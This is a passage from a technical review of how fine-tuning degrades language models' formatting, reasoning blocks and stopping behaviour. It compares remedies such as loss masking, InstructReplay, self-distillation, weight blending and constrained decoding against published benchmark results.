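Instruction tuning may itself make a model fragile by tying its abilities to a few standard ways of responding. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested this by adding small restrictions to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. The eight restrictions included bans on commas, bullet points and the word "the". GPT-4o then rated each restricted response alongside an unrestricted one for comprehensiveness, from 1 to 10.

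| Model | Pretrained-only: unrestricted, restricted | Instruction-tuned: unrestricted, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4, 5.9 | 8.9, 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8, 6.2 | 9.0, 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.0, 5.3 | 8.3, 6.8 |

The instruction-tuned models lost between 17% and 48% of their score. The pretrained-only models' scores changed much less, and the pretrained-only Qwen model improved slightly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes this fragility.

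The pretrained-only models also started from lower scores, so they had less room to fall. Even with the restrictions, the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models scored higher than their pretrained-only versions, and only the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored lower. This comparison is rough because the judge rated each pair of responses separately. The smaller drop therefore shows that the pretrained-only models are more consistent, but not that they give better answers under the restrictions.

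The instruction-tuned models still had most of the ability they seemed to lose. When told from the start to avoid commas or "the", Llama wrote 49% as much as it normally would and Qwen wrote 13%. When they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to follow the rule, they wrote 96% and 59% as much. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost 35% of its score, compared with 26% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the two come from different releases and may also differ in their instruction tuning.

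The team also trained probes to predict response length from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The probes worked well for instruction-tuned models, especially those with the largest losses, and failed for the two pretrained-only models tested. This is weaker support than it appears, because the prompts came with and without a restriction, and a probe could predict much of the length just by detecting the restriction. Such a probe would work best where restrictions shorten responses most.

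These experiments don't change the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. In the most suggestive one, a prompt that banned openings such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average response from 448 words to 113 and reduced its comprehensiveness by 40%. Fine-tuning on short answers also changes how a response begins, and could likewise stop the model from starting its usual long, structured reply. That would explain why Shi and colleagues' models lost length, formatting and instruction following together. A direct test would be to give the fine-tuned model the first few words of the starting model's reply and check whether it then follows the instructions.

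### What a controlled test would vary

Model families always differ in several factors at once. To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers would need models that differ in that factor and little else.

| Factor | A controlled comparison |
|---|---|
| Who opens the block | Two copies of one model with the same reasoning training, where only one has a template that inserts the opening tag |
| How the model learned to reason | Copies of one pretrained-only model that learn through supervised examples or reinforcement learning until they write valid blocks equally often |
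| Size | Several sizes from one family, all with the same template and type of reasoning training |
| Length of pretraining | Checkpoints from one pretraining run, each with its learning rate lowered in the same way before instruction tuning |
| Chat-like text | Copies of one model whose pretraining differs only in the share of instruction data |

The last comparison may not require a full pretraining run. Olmo 3's developers added instruction data in a separate stage of 100 billion tokens, so researchers could repeat only that stage, leaving out the instruction data.

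The same number of training steps can also change two models by very different amounts. A model may seem to keep its output format only because it has barely learned the new task. Researchers should therefore compare models once they have learned the new task equally well, as well as after equal training.

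## How to keep or restore format and stopping

A method that preserves a model's format is useful only if the model still learns the new task. Developers can change which tokens count in the loss or what the training data contain, limit how far the weights move, or modify the weights after training. Software can also enforce a format at run time without changing the weights.

### Leaving the missing reasoning out of the loss

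Loss masking can exclude from the loss the few tokens that teach a model to skip its reasoning. Twist and colleagues put an empty reasoning block in every chemistry example and tried two masks. Block masking excludes only the empty block, while response-only training also excludes the user's question. With either mask, the empty block serves only as context for the answer, which still counts toward the loss.

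They compared both masks with distillation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini supplied the missing reasoning. Each cell gives the valid reasoning rate, then the accuracy at the end of training, in percent.

| Model | Test | Ordinary training, default format | Block masking | Response-only | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 0.0, 54.1 | 81.4, 42.8 | 83.0, 45.1 | 99.2, 50.8 |
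| | GSM8K | 60.2, 79.5 | 99.8, 96.5 | 99.6, 96.5 | 99.6, 96.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 0.0, 53.5 | 75.4, 44.3 | 82.0, 50.0 | 97.9, 44.7 |
| | GSM8K | 99.4, 92.4 | 100.0, 94.7 | 100.0, 92.6 | 100.0, 92.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 0.2, 54.5 | 61.7, 41.8 | 53.7, 38.9 | 98.2, 55.3 |
| | GSM8K | 58.6, 69.9 | 100.0, 71.7 | 99.0, 77.5 | 100.0, 68.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 59.2, 19.9 | 61.9, 20.7 | 71.3, 31.8 | 23.6, 10.9 |
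| | GSM8K | 44.9, 41.4 | 69.3, 64.8 | 52.5, 49.8 | 21.9, 21.1 |

For every model except Olmo, masking kept the valid rate on chemistry close to or above its level before training. Chemistry accuracy was lower than after ordinary training, partly because the models again left some of their reasoning unfinished. With block masking, Qwen3-8B got 52.5% of the answers right when its block was valid, but 18.2% of its blocks were truncated.

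Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid block for nearly every GSM8K problem under all three methods, but its accuracy stayed well below the 85.9% it scored before training.

Masking can also do worse than training on the same data without a mask. On GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B kept 79.7% valid blocks when the loss counted the empty blocks and 69.3% when the loss ignored them. Llama-R1-8B showed a similar gap on chemistry, with 70.9% unmasked and 61.7% masked. Both differences are close to the margin of error, but they are a reason to test the unmasked version too.

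Masking adds practically no computation. The main difficulty is finding the tokens to mask, since every model family marks its reasoning differently. Twist and colleagues released the ThinkPack library, which does this for common formats. Any mask must still leave the end token in the loss, or training may weaken the model's ability to stop, as it did in the partly trained Baidu model.

### Adding the missing reasoning

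GPT-5-mini wrote the reasoning summaries from each question and its correct answer. This took about 3,400 requests for 2,674 examples, because many first attempts gave no usable reasoning. A developer with confidential data may not be able to send it to an outside model.

Distillation gave the highest valid rates on chemistry for three models and the lowest for Olmo. Olmo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.5% to 21.1% after distillation, almost entirely because it left blocks unclosed. Only 21.9% of its outputs had a valid block, and 96.4% of those were correct.

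When training examples lack reasoning, the starting model can also write it, which avoids the need for a stronger teacher model. *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova*, an Amazon post that HKU SPACE AI Hub republished, describes this method for Nova 2 Lite. However, the model may reason its way to a different answer from the one in the data. Training on these examples could teach it to ignore its reasoning, so it seems sensible to drop or regenerate them.

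### Replaying the starting model's answers

InstructReplay, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, protects a model's general behaviour while it learns new facts. Before training, the starting model answers 9,600 general instructions once. They are split equally between instruction following, academic questions, maths, code and translation. Each training step then combines 32 examples of new facts with 32 of these saved answers:

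$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new facts, and $h$ is an instruction followed by the beginning of its saved answer. The starting model's next-token probabilities are $p_0$, and those of the model in training are $p_\theta$. The factor $\lambda$ was 0.25. The KL term compares the probabilities of all tokens, including the end token, at every position, so it penalises the model in training for becoming more likely than the starting model to stop mid-answer, or less likely to stop at the end.

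The next table compares InstructReplay with standard fine-tuning and six other methods, with results averaged over three models and two subjects. The decline is the average drop across five general benchmarks, with any gain counted as zero. The last column covers only training Qwen3-4B on the biomedical facts, not preparation such as generating or rewriting answers.

| Method | What changes | New facts learned (points) | General decline (points) | GPU-hours |
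|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | – | 15.2 | 28.1 | – |
| LoRA | Trains only small additions to the weights | 5.1 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-Rewrite | The starting model rewrites the target answers | 12.7 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| SDFT | The model learns from its own attempts | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 |
| DFT | Target tokens that the model finds unlikely count less | 2.9 | 30.6 | 1.1 |
| RAFT | Refined answers, plus guidance from the starting model | 16.2 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
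| Domain-KL | A KL term on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| InstructReplay | A KL term on saved general answers | 15.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

InstructReplay also preserved the answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the parser failed to read 72 of 1,620 replies after InstructReplay, compared with 721 after standard fine-tuning and 96 for the starting models.

InstructReplay's advantage is large, but the comparison somewhat favours it because Shi and colleagues tuned its settings more than those of the rival methods. They tuned them on two of the six combinations of model and subject, then used the same settings for the other four, where InstructReplay still led. Measured by facts learned minus general decline, its lead over the best rival in each case was statistically significant for all three models on the biomedical facts, but for none on the technical facts.

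The saved instructions also cover the same kinds of task as the benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the method protects abilities those instructions don't cover, such as handling long documents.

The same goes for the reasoning block, because the models generated their saved answers with reasoning switched off. Replaying answers with reasoning would be the obvious extension, but it would require raising the 512-token limit. Even without reasoning, between 34% and 41% of the saved answers reached that limit. At the current limit, most reasoning blocks would be cut off before the closing tag, which the replay would need to protect.

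### Whose answers to replay

The table compares variants of the method to show which part matters. It lists the replayed text, how training matches it, and the average results. "Sampled tokens" means ordinary training on the saved text, without the KL term.

| Replayed text | Matched by | IFEval change (points) | General decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 |
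| Text the starting model wrote without any prompt | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Sampled tokens | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| The starting model's answers to the same instructions | Sampled tokens | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| The starting model's answers to the same instructions | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The form of the loss makes little difference, as expected, because at each position, training on tokens sampled from the starting model moves the weights in the same direction on average as the KL term, but with more noise. Replaying the dataset's answers instead of the model's own more than doubles the decline.

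Who wrote the answers may not explain all of that gap. Shi and colleagues cut the dataset's answers at 512 tokens and added an end token, whereas the starting model's answers have no end token if they reached the limit. The dataset version may therefore have taught the models to stop partway through long answers. Many of its answers also began with the stray empty reasoning block that SmolLM3 learned. InstructReplay's lead over the dataset version was statistically clear in two of the six settings.

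Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents mixed with replies to general chat prompts (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). Replies written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved chat ability better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B, so a better model's replies aren't necessarily better to mix in.

Adding chat data prevented most of the loss in instruction following, but not all of it. Training on documents alone raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 43% and lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data, the scores were 36% and 79%. No mixture kept IFEval at 85%, and in a separate run Qwen3-32B got worse when it trained only on its own replies. Thinking Machines suggests that the weights drift because each small batch differs slightly from the model's probabilities. A KL term avoids this at the start of training because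 its gradient is zero while the two models it compares agree.

### Smaller updates

In the comparison above, models trained with LoRA lost half as much general ability as with standard fine-tuning, but learned only a third as many new facts. They lost 2.7 points for every point gained, compared with 1.8 for standard fine-tuning. On the technical questions, LoRA left SmolLM3-3B slightly worse at the new facts, and the model still lost 14.9 points elsewhere. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA learned less from the company's documents and still weakened instruction following. LoRA saves memory, but neither result shows that it reliably protects behaviour.

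Stopping training earlier also limits the update, and for Olmo-3-7B it worked better than masking or distillation. Twist and colleagues reported results for each model at the point where its chemistry accuracy peaked. At its peak, Olmo with ordinary empty blocks had 32.0% accuracy, and 92.6% of its GSM8K outputs still had a valid block. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 22.9% and 79.7%. The peak accuracy is a little inflated because they picked the peak using the chemistry test questions, but they did not use GSM8K to choose it.

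Early stopping requires only some extra testing during training, but it would not have preserved Qwen3-8B's format. When that model's chemistry score with empty blocks peaked, it no longer produced valid blocks on chemistry and did so on only 61.9% of GSM8K problems.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate text that it might never have written. On-policy training instead lets the model write its own answer and then corrects it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* proposes a version called SDFT, in which one model plays both student and teacher. The student sees only the question $x$. The teacher also sees a worked answer $c$ and a request to respond in its own way, "including the thinking process". Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's on the text $y$ that the student wrote:

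$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

Shenfeld and colleagues got better results in practice when they took the KL divergence in the other direction. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

The method should disturb the format less, because a model that has just read an example still writes largely in its own style. On a tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model. Each cell in the next table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the new task, followed by its IFEval score, which was 74.3% before training.

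| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2, 35.3 | 70.2, 66.8 |
| Tool use | 63.2, 49.8 | 70.6, 71.9 |
| Medical questions | 35.5, 56.6 | 40.2, 72.3 |

SDFT also worked on the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B, which masking and distillation had failed to protect. SDFT on medical answers without reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers had lowered it. Outputs still averaged 4,180 tokens, though that doesn't show how many reasoning blocks the model closed.

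The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times the training time. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from the example in its prompt. Some student models copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher model, such as "Based on the text...". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

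SDFT did much worse in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, with a general decline of 14.2 points. Their models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the worked answers were about 30 tokens long, so the teacher may itself have answered briefly. DFT's results also differed between the two studies, so neither method's results in one setting reliably predict its results in another. DFT had the largest decline in Shi and colleagues' comparison, but it kept IFEval at 60% or higher on all three tasks in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues.

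Other studies disagree about whether on-policy training generally preserves earlier abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned programming from its own attempts, with itself as teacher. Training on the teacher's saved answers instead taught it less and lowered its scores more on other tests, including IFEval. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites later work in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting when a model learned several things in turn, and concludes that learning from its own outputs need not preserve a model's earlier abilities.

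### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

On-policy distillation can also repair a model that has lost some of its behaviour. Thinking Machines took a Qwen3-8B it had trained on documents and had it answer general chat prompts, while the original Qwen3-8B scored every token. Training then made tokens less likely if the original model gave them a low probability. Starting from the model trained with 30% chat data, this raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83% and the score on company questions from 36% to 41%.

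That recovery looks nearly complete mainly because the chat data had already prevented most of the damage. The repair recovered four of the remaining six points. Shenfeld and colleagues applied the same procedure to more heavily damaged models. After chemistry training, it raised the IFEval score from 35.3% to 52.9%, still far below the original 74.3%. Across their three tasks, it recovered 38% to 62% of the loss. The procedure also requires a second round of training, in which the model generates text and the original model scores it.

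This kind of repair may not cure loops. The original model scores each token given the preceding text, so after a long repetition it can also give another copy a high probability. When the model reasons badly inside its reasoning block, a short course of ordinary training on complete reasoning may be an easier first attempt. Such training quickly restored the maths reasoning of Sheikh's drilled model.

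A developer can also move the fine-tuned weights partway back towards the starting model's by blending the two sets, as Lan and colleagues did with two Qwen3 models. For its Nova models, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests a share of 0.7 for the fine-tuned weights when the developer is unsure, and between 0.3 and 0.7 when training builds on an earlier fine-tuned version. A higher share favours the new task, and a lower one preserves more of the model's general ability. Blending takes no further training, but the developer has to test several shares.

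Blending in more of a model that has the format may not restore it gradually, because a tag can appear or vanish suddenly as the proportions change, as it did in blends of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. When a merge causes the damage, null-space projection can instead remove the part of the weight change that affects the tags.

### Imposing a format at run time

Constrained decoding restricts which token the program may pick next. From a set of rules, such as the grammar of JSON, the program works out the set $A$ of allowed tokens. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

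$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A$$

Constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax for every completed output, however badly fine-tuning has damaged the model's formatting. It needs no training, but the serving software must have access to the token probabilities and check the format's rules at each step.

The rules can't make the content correct. A valid JSON form can hold the wrong diagnosis, and a request such as "write this for a child" is hard to turn into a list of allowed tokens. The restriction may also lower the quality of an answer. If the allowed tokens have a combined probability of only 1%, the model has to continue from text it would otherwise rarely have written.

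The rule that can restore a reasoning block depends on how the model lost it. If fine-tuning taught the model to omit the block, the program can insert the opening tag. If the model learned to write empty blocks, inserting the tag doesn't help, because the model already writes it. The program must instead forbid the closing tag for the first few tokens, or start the reasoning with a phrase such as "Let me break this down step by step", which ThinkPack can add. The restored reasoning may still be poor.

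Inserting the closing tag of a reasoning block can recover an answer that the model has already worked out, as it did for the clinical models of Adewuyi and colleagues. It can't replace reasoning the model hasn't done, and some models keep reasoning after the inserted tag.

Rules can also stop a model from running on after its answer. Once a JSON object is complete, they allow only the end token. But a text field inside the object can still grow without limit unless the rules set a maximum length.

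If a model stops too soon, the program can forbid the end token until the output meets a condition. Twist and colleagues required at least 32 tokens in all their tests, but Olmo-3-7B still ended many outputs inside the reasoning block. A stricter rule would forbid the end token until the block closes, though the model might then write only filler instead of the rest of its reasoning. When Sheikh added "Wait" to make a damaged model continue, the model recovered very little of its lost accuracy.
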